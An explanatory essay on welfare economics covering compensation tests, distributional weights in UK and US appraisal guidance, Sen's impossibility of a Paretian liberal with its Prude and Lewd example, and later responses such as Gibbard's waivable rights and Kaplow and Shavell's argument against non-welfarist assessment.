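Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that the comparison should cover every division of the goods in each state. He used the utility frontier, which shows the best combinations of well-being that people can reach by dividing a given total of goods. With *x*'s goods, the frontier runs in a straight line from (0, 24), where Eve has everything, to (24, 12), where Adam has all the apples and Eve all the loaves. It then runs to (30, 0), where Adam has everything. With *y*'s goods, it runs from (0, 30) through (12, 24) to (24, 0).

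These frontiers cross at (16, 16). *y*'s goods can give Eve more than *x*'s can if Adam gets less than 16, and *x*'s goods can give her more if he gets more than 16. Samuelson would call one state better than another only if its frontier lay entirely outside the other's, so he would not rank these two.

A total of 12 apples and 12 loaves would have a frontier outside both of the others. But a move from *x* to those goods could hurt Adam. If Eve took everything, his utility would fall from 4 to 0 while hers rose from 22 to 36. Samuelson's comparison establishes that everyone could gain, but someone would still have to make the transfers, and lump-sum transfers are rarely possible.

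Lozada gives an extreme case of this problem, in which a change passes the compensation test even though it makes everyone worse off. Any change that increases the total of some goods and reduces none will pass, because redistribution could always make everyone better off than before. Suppose Adam has 12 apples and Eve has 12 loaves, for utilities of (24, 24). The economy then grows to 13 of each, but Adam ends up with the loaves and Eve with the apples, for utilities of (13, 13). Swapping would give them (26, 26), so growth has made a Pareto improvement possible while harming both. Lozada notes that the usual version of the test, which compares the gainers' willingness to pay with the losers' losses, would reject this change because there are no gainers.

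National income is not a reliable substitute for comparing utility frontiers. At *x*, a loaf costs twice as much as an apple, because Eve holds both goods and values them in that ratio. If an apple costs 1 and a loaf 2, *x*'s goods are worth 24 and *y*'s 30. At *y*, Adam holds both goods and an apple costs twice as much as a loaf. If a loaf costs 1 and an apple 2, *y*'s goods are worth 24 and *x*'s 30. Each state therefore has the higher national income at the other's prices. Samuelson showed more generally that a rise in the value of national output, even at the new prices, does not prove that the utility frontier has moved outwards.

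### Adding up gains in money

Economists rarely have utility frontiers to compare, so they estimate each person's gain or loss in money and add up the results. One common measure is the compensating variation. For a gainer, it is the most money the person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For a loser, it is the payment that would make up for the loss, counted as a negative number. If the sum is positive, it seems that the gainers could compensate the losers.

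Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this does not follow when prices change. Suppose an economy always has 12 apples and 12 loaves. Adam starts with 2 apples and Eve has everything else, which gives Adam and Eve utilities of (4, 34). After a change, Eve has 2 loaves and Adam has everything else, for utilities of (34, 4). Both outcomes are efficient and the total goods are the same, so neither can pass Kaldor's test against the other.

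After the change, an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1. Adam's goods are worth 34, and he could reach his old utility of 4 by spending 4, so his gain is 30. Eve's goods are worth 2, and she would need 17 loaves, costing 17, to reach her old utility of 34, so her loss is 15. Adam's gain minus Eve's loss is +15. By symmetry, the sum for moving back is also +15, measured at the prices that hold after that move.

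The apparent surplus comes from pricing Eve's compensation at one loaf per unit of money. She would need 17 loaves to be fully compensated, but only 12 exist. Adam would have to give her apples as well, which would leave him with only his original 2 apples.

Boadway's case is typical. As Feldman reports, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1990 that for a move between two efficient outcomes, the sum of compensating variations is never negative and is generally positive if relative prices change and people respond to them. Almost any such move would therefore pass a test based on this sum, and so would the move back. Money totals are consistent when there is only one good or when relative prices stay the same. Cost-benefit studies usually assume that relative prices stay the same, which is more plausible for a local bridge than for a national trade policy.

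Just and colleagues defend cost-benefit analysis against the charge that Scitovsky's reversal discredits it, arguing that reversals need unusual conditions. If production possibilities stay the same, at least one good must be inferior, meaning that people buy less of it as they get richer. To prove this, they compare the most people would pay for a change with the least they would accept to go without it. For normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer, the second amount is at least as large as the first. So if the amounts people would pay add up to more than zero, the amounts they would accept do too. The reverse move passes the compensation test only if that second total is below zero, so it fails.

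Reversals can also happen with normal goods if production possibilities change and the old and new frontiers cross, so that each allows combinations of goods the other does not. The apples and loaves are an example, since each state has more of one good and less of the other. Just and colleagues reply that new technology and public infrastructure usually expand what an economy can produce without removing any options. Where frontiers cross, they recommend looking at the outer edge of all available options together, because governments can usually adjust the size of a project instead of choosing between two fixed versions. They add that a reversal cannot occur if the gainers actually compensate the losers.

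This is a reasonable answer to critics who reject cost-benefit analysis merely because reversals are possible. It is less helpful when a government faces two fixed alternatives with different mixes of goods. It also does not solve Boadway's problem. Their proof measures gains and losses in units of one good, whereas his problem arises when analysts value people's gains at market prices that differ between the two outcomes.

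### Gains to the rich and losses to the poor

Even a consistent compensation test would be open to an objection about distribution. In Ian Little's example, one rich man gains £1 billion while a million poor people lose £900 each. Because he could cover their total loss of £900 million and keep £100 million, the change passes the test even if he pays them nothing.

Defenders of the test can reply that people who lose from one of a government's many decisions may gain from another, and that the government can deal with inequality through taxes and benefits. The first reply fails if the same people keep losing. The second depends on the government actually making the transfers, which Kaldor left to politics.

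Measuring gains by willingness to pay also favours people who have more money. Lozada illustrates this with theft. If a thief would pay £100 for a painting and its owner would accept £60 for it, the theft passes the compensation test, leaving aside its effects on other people's incentives. If the thief is too poor to pay £60, the same theft fails, however much he wants the painting.

### Distributional weights in government practice

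Governments use cost-benefit analysis to appraise public projects and regulations. An unweighted analysis values a pound equally whoever receives it, so it has the same weakness as the compensation test in Little's example. One remedy is to give more weight to the gains and losses of people with lower incomes.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, gives a formula for this:

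weight of a group = (median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, based on a review of international evidence. An extra £1 counts as about £2.46 for a group with half the national median income and about 41p for a group with twice the median.

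With these weights, the change in Little's example becomes a net loss. If the poor people have half the median income and the rich man has 100 times the median, the £900 million loss counts as about £2.2 billion and the £1 billion gain as about £2.5 million.

But weights can also favour wasteful projects. A project that takes £2 from a household with the median income to give £1 to one with half that income would pass, since the weighted gain of £2.46 is more than the £2 loss. If the government can transfer money at a lower cost through taxes and benefits, it would do better to help the poorer household that way.

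HM Treasury allows weighting but does not require it for every proposal. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted figures, so ministers can see what difference the weights make. If a proposal aims to redistribute, or has very large distributional effects, the analysis must show how it affects different groups' welfare.

It can also be hard to tell who receives a benefit. If a faster train service raises rents along the line, some of the passengers' gains go to their landlords. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study the British transport ministry published in May 2026, considers how benefits pass from one market to another.

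Weights bring back the interpersonal comparisons that the compensation test was meant to avoid. Income data cannot show how much an extra pound is worth to one person compared with another. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating this needs strong assumptions, because there is no objective way to compare well-being between people, and concludes that choosing weights requires judgement. He also thinks that older people would probably get smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to live, and that many voters might not accept this.

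The United States adopted guidance on weighting benefits and costs by income in 2023 and withdrew it just over a year later. The guidance was part of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for federal agencies that analyse regulations. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the November 2023 version let agencies apply these weights, with a recommended exponent of 1.4. With that exponent, an extra dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income. Agencies still had to report unweighted totals, but they could use the weighted ones as their main estimates unless these were less informative about the regulation's effects on welfare.

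The budget office rescinded this version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. A White House list of the office's memoranda includes no later memorandum on Circular A-4 through June 2026. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, which supported the 2023 revision, reports that agencies rarely do this meaningfully.

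The omission matters most for rules whose main purpose is to move money. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis is of little use for many tax and benefit rules because it ignores their distributional and fiscal goals. If a rule moves $100 million from taxpayers to poor families and costs $2 million to administer, the families' gain cancels out the taxpayers' loss in an unweighted total, and the rule appears as a net cost of $2 million. Leiserson and Bryant would still have analysts examine whether such costs are justified, but in a framework that accounts for the transfer.

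## Sen's proof that the Pareto principle conflicts with personal liberty

The Pareto criterion can't rank options when people's interests conflict, so cost-benefit analysts have to add something to it. In 1970 the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that it can also cause problems when everyone agrees, where it had seemed safe. He showed that the weak Pareto principle conflicts with even a very small amount of personal liberty.

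*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a common complaint about majority voting, that it can override personal choices. If you want pink walls and most people would prefer you had white ones, society should still let you have pink. It should also let you choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if the majority has a preference.

### Three conditions

Sen's social ranking orders complete social states, each of which describes everything in a society, down to the colour of each person's walls. He requires the rule that produces the ranking to meet three conditions.

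- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **The weak Pareto principle:** if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people are each decisive over one pair of outcomes. A person is decisive over *x* and *y* if the social ranking of the two follows that person's strict preference in either direction, whatever anyone else wants.

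The two outcomes in a pair would normally differ only in some private matter, such as the colour of one person's walls. Freedom to choose a wall colour would cover a huge number of pairs, because everything else in society could vary. Sen's condition requires only that two people each have the final say over one pair.

He also asks little of the social ranking, only that it be free of cycles, so that any finite set of outcomes contains at least one that no other in the set beats. Arrow required a complete and fully transitive ordering, as Sen recalls in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. A ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* but ties *x* with *z* would fail Arrow's requirement and meet Sen's. Arrow's other conditions become compatible once the ranking only has to avoid cycles, as Geist (2009) notes in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set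 of lecture slides on the theorem, but Sen's conditions remain incompatible.

### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a sexually explicit novel by D. H. Lawrence. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
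| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude finds the book disgusting but would rather read it than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would prefer that Prude be made to read it.

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, personal liberty means that Prude decides. Prude would rather not read it, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd decides and would rather read it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both people prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto principle requires society to rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, with each option ranked below another.

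Geist explains that the conflict remains even if society only chooses an outcome instead of ranking them all, provided the conditions are restated to apply to choices. Society must then not choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one, or if a person who is decisive over a pair containing it prefers the other outcome in that pair. Unanimity rules out "Lewd", Prude's liberty rules out "Prude" and Lewd's liberty rules out "nobody", so there is no outcome left to choose.

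### The general proof

The conflict does not need a shared book, or even a shared outcome. Suppose Ann is decisive over *x* and *y*, Ben is decisive over *z* and *w*, and all four outcomes are different. Because the rule must handle any combination of rankings, it must handle this one:

- Ann ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst.
- Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.
- Everyone else prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*.

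The social ranking then has to satisfy four requirements.

1. *x* is above *y*, because Ann prefers it and is decisive over that pair.
2. *y* is above *z*, because everyone prefers it.
3. *z* is above *w*, because Ben prefers it and is decisive over that pair.
4. *w* is above *x*, because everyone prefers it.

This is again a cycle, so no rule can meet all three conditions. If the two pairs share one outcome, rankings like those of Prude and Lewd produce a cycle of three outcomes. If Ann and Ben are decisive over the same pair, any disagreement about it produces a contradiction.

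The proof uses each person's power in one direction only. Ann's preference for *x* over *y* must determine how society ranks the two, but a preference for *y* over *x* need not. Geist shows that these one-way powers are enough for the theorem, provided that the two people's powers are not both for the same outcome or both against the same one.

### Wishes about other people's lives

Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book only because each cares so strongly about what the other reads. One response is to assume that people have no such preferences. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) describes a society in which each person has a separate sphere and their well-being depends on nothing outside it. Everyone can then have complete freedom over how they sleep, since it doesn't affect anyone else. But Parikh points out that a man who snores when he sleeps on his back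 affects his wife, and that Prude and Lewd don't have separate spheres when there is only one copy of the book.

A less drastic restriction is enough. Chang reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2000) that Sen observed that the conflict disappears if at least one person respects everyone's rights and wants only their preference for respecting those rights to count. If Lewd thinks that people should read what they like, he no longer favours making Prude read the book, so there is no unanimous preference to follow. Both principles then survive, but only in societies that contain such a person, which a constitution can't guarantee.

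Sen himself blamed the Pareto principle for the conflict. He granted that a community's unanimous preferences carry great weight, but he thought the principle unacceptable "as a universal rule". On this view, someone deciding what society should do may discount some of a person's preferences. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd would not count in deciding what Lewd may read, so society could let Lewd read it even though both would prefer that Prude read it.

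Sen's answer is to keep liberty and give up the Pareto principle in cases of this kind. It also requires looking at why people prefer what they do, whereas the rules in his theorem use only their rankings. Geist argues that this is difficult in practice, because Prude's ranking would be the same whether Prude is merely nosy or worries that Lewd will harm others after reading a "dangerous" book.

### Waiving and trading rights

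Other critics thought Sen had defined liberty badly. In 1971 Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism does not generally presume in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that a freedom that lasts only until somebody objects is an "empty box". Liberals typically have to defend someone who wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view when others, perhaps all of them, think they shouldn't. The critics' version of liberty avoids a conflict with the Pareto principle because it requires nothing beyond that principle.

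The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a more promising suggestion in 1974, which Chang defends at length. People keep a protected sphere but can waive their rights within it. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is Prude's worst outcome, so Prude does better to waive his right. That removes the requirement that "nobody" rank above "Prude", and the cycle disappears. "Prude" now ranks above "Lewd" and "Lewd" above "nobody", so Prude reads the book.

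In practice, the two could make a contract that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought it plainly wrong to call the result illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important rights that liberals defend. Brian Barry similarly held that liberty protects people from unwanted interference but does not stop them from trading away the choices it protects. The economist Peter Bernholz concluded from Sen's proof that in some situations society should use a rule other than liberalism.

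Sen replied that the contract would be hard to enforce, because Lewd could not make sure that Prude read the book once he had it. Prude also has a motive to cheat, since once Lewd has given up his claim, Prude would most like to leave the book unread. Checking on him would require the kind of intrusion that liberals oppose. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objected that no liberal state would get involved in a contract about private reading.

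Sen's point is a good reply to anyone who expects free bargaining to lead to an efficient outcome, as it would if contracts cost nothing to make and enforce, but not to Gibbard's claim about consistency. A rule with waivable rights can rank "Prude" first without contradiction, even if no court could bring about that outcome. Chang argues that the difficulty of carrying out a trade does not show that the trade would be undesirable, and Sen accepted this.

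Sen also objected that Prude or Lewd might not want the contract. Lewd may think that people should mind their own business, and so turn down a deal that would make him happier. Chang answers that if Lewd refuses, he does not prefer "Prude" to "Lewd" all things considered. There is then no unanimous preference, so the Pareto principle does not apply.

Sen and Chang mean different things by "preference" here. Sen means a person's happiness or desires, so "Prude" can still be better for both even if Lewd would never choose it. Chang thinks a Pareto principle based on this meaning has little moral force, since it tells society to give people a benefit they would rather forgo. He adds that it would create a conflict even in a society of one person, who would enjoy a book but declines to read it on principle. Chang's objection seems right as an answer to Sen's dilemma about what society should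 do. Sen could still ask what Lewd himself ought to do, and later did, but that is a question about personal conduct.

Gibbard's solution satisfies the Pareto principle for every combination of preferences and still protects people from interference they don't want. But the Pareto principle always overrides personal rights when the two conflict, which Sen thought hard to justify. Chang defends this by arguing that a right is overridden only when its holder cares more about something else. Sen moved partway towards this position, writing in 1992 that he saw no reason why rights of this kind should not in general be open to exchange by mutual agreement.

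### Rights outside the social ranking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what society may choose and do not belong in a social ranking. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking can then guide the choice among the remaining possibilities.

James Buchanan made a related objection in 1996. A social state specifies everything, including who reads what, so Buchanan argued that once society has chosen one, individuals have nothing left to choose. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) recounts two journal debates about Sen's theorem, and Buchanan's objection came in the second.

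Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura made this idea precise in 1992. They described rights as the actions each player may choose in a game whose outcome depends on everyone's choices. Geist presents their example, in which two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. Person 1 wants the shirts to match and person 2 wants them to differ.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
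| Person 1 | both white | both blue | 1 blue, 2 white | 1 white, 2 blue |
| Person 2 | 1 blue, 2 white | 1 white, 2 blue | both white | both blue |

Neither knows what the other will wear, so each picks the shirt with the less bad worst case. Person 1 wears blue because white could lead to their worst outcome, and person 2 wears white because blue could lead to theirs. Both have chosen their own shirts freely. Yet the outcome differs from "both white" only in person 1's shirt, and person 1 prefers "both white". By Sen's definition, society has failed to respect person 1's liberty.

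Sen's kind of decisiveness can produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. Suppose each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. Person 1 wants the shirts to match, and person 2 wants them to differ. In every outcome, one of them would rather change shirts, so every outcome is ruled out.

The example is strong evidence that decisiveness poorly describes the freedom to choose a shirt, but it doesn't remove the conflict with efficiency. Suppose Lewd is offered the book first and Prude gets it only if Lewd declines. Lewd knows that Prude would leave it unread, so he takes it, and both like this outcome less than "Prude". If Prude is offered the book first, he reads it to keep it from Lewd, and the outcome is efficient. Efficiency therefore depends here on the rules of the game. But if each had his own copy and made his own choice, with the same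 tastes and the same stronger wishes about the other's reading, Prude would refuse to read and Lewd would read, whoever chose first, even though both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd not.

Treating rights as limits or as moves protects free choice completely and avoids contradictory rankings, but it does not guarantee that free choices will lead to an efficient outcome.

Sen's problem also arises under some other accounts of liberty. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, in which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* formalises this idea and finds it very similar to Sen's condition, so a version of the same theorem applies. Republicans cannot easily avoid this conflict by restricting people's preferences. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later found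 that individual rights could conflict with the Pareto principle even when each person can describe and understand the same events differently.

### Turning the conflict against fairness

Sen used the conflict to question the Pareto principle, whereas the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used a similar conflict to question fairness and rights. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they defend welfarism, the view that judgements about policy should depend only on people's utilities. A welfarist can care about how utility is distributed, but cannot give weight to anything else, such as whether punishments fit crimes.

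Their argument compares two situations in which each person has the same utility in both. For example, ten people might each have a utility of 50 under either of two legal systems, with punishments that fit the crimes only in the first. A social score adds up the utilities and gives 10 extra points for fitting punishments, so the first system scores 510 and the second 500. If everyone under the second system then gets enough extra food to raise their utility to 50.5, all ten prefer that system, but its score of 505 is still lower than the first system's.

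The general proof works the same way. If a social score depends on anything besides utility, it must differ between some pair of situations with the same utilities. Kaplow and Shavell take the lower-scoring situation and give everyone slightly more of a good that they all want. They assume that the score is continuous in this good, meaning that it doesn't jump when the amount changes slightly. If the addition is small enough, this situation therefore still scores lower than the other, even though everyone is better off in it. They conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can give independent weight to fairness.

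One answer is that welfarism has unattractive consequences of its own. In a case of Sen's that Chang discusses, a poorer person gains at a richer person's expense. In one version the government redistributes money, and in the other it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both versions, a welfarist has to judge them equally good.

Chang also denies that the proof rules out fairness, because a theory can contain several principles and put the Pareto principle first. Under such a theory, society should adopt any policy that everyone prefers, and fairness helps decide whose interests should prevail only when preferences conflict. This applies Gibbard's idea more widely, since people can invoke a right to fair treatment but would waive it if everyone would gain.

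Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that the basis for judging a policy should change with trivial facts. Suppose a reform benefits everyone, but one person gains only a penny. On Chang's theory, fairness is irrelevant to judging this reform, but it would matter if that person lost a penny instead. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because someone bears a loss for other people's benefit only in the second.

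In the example of the legal systems, the system with fitting punishments ranks higher under Chang's approach when utilities are equal, but the other system ranks higher as soon as it gives everyone even slightly more food. Kaplow and Shavell's continuity condition rules out such jumps, and their theorem implies that any theory like Chang's must contain one. The Pareto principle therefore commits people to welfarism when combined with continuity, but not on its own, and a person who thinks unanimity is special has some reason to reject continuity.

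Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang raised a narrower objection in 2003. They accepted the result for a single society with one fixed set of utilities, but pointed out that social choice theorists usually take welfarism to require the same method for every possible set. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply under the same title, agreed that extending the result to every set needs further assumptions. They considered this irrelevant because, even within a single society, ordinary ideas of fairness depend on more than utility.

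### Liberty and unanimity under uncertainty

People may also disagree about what is likely to happen. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, works out when a social planner can meet both a Pareto requirement and a liberty requirement in such cases.

Each person *i* has a utility function uᵢ and a function cᵢ(p), which measures how implausible they find a set of probabilities p and is zero for those they find most plausible. A person considers prospect *f* at least as good as *g* if, for every p, the expected utility of *f* falls short of that of *g* by at most cᵢ(p). The permitted shortfall is larger when p is less plausible. The planner has functions u₀ and c₀ of the same kind.

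The Pareto requirement covers only outcomes without uncertainty. If everyone finds one at least as good as another, so must the planner. The liberty requirement covers choices that matter to one person alone, such as the colour of that person's shirt. The planner must follow that person's preference, including their view of the risks. Nakamura assumes that for each person there is some pair of outcomes that only they care about. The planner then meets both requirements exactly when there are weights αᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant β such that:

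- u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β
- c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person *i* and every p

The planner must find some probabilities most plausible, so c₀(p) is zero for at least one p. The second line then forces cᵢ(p) to be zero at that p for everyone with a positive weight. If no set of probabilities is most plausible to everyone, at least one person must get a weight of zero. This holds even for tiny disagreements, so if Ann finds a 50% chance of rain most plausible and Ben finds 51% most plausible, with no ties, the planner has to ignore one of them.

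These conditions do not settle Sen's problem, because the liberty requirement applies only when everyone else is indifferent, and Prude and Lewd are not indifferent to each other's reading. The requirement is close to the freedom that Sen called an empty box, and Nakamura lists it among the conditions weaker than the full Pareto principle. To meet it, the planner need only rank Ben's preferred option at least as high as the alternative, so a planner who gives Ben zero weight can treat all the options in his private choices as equally good.
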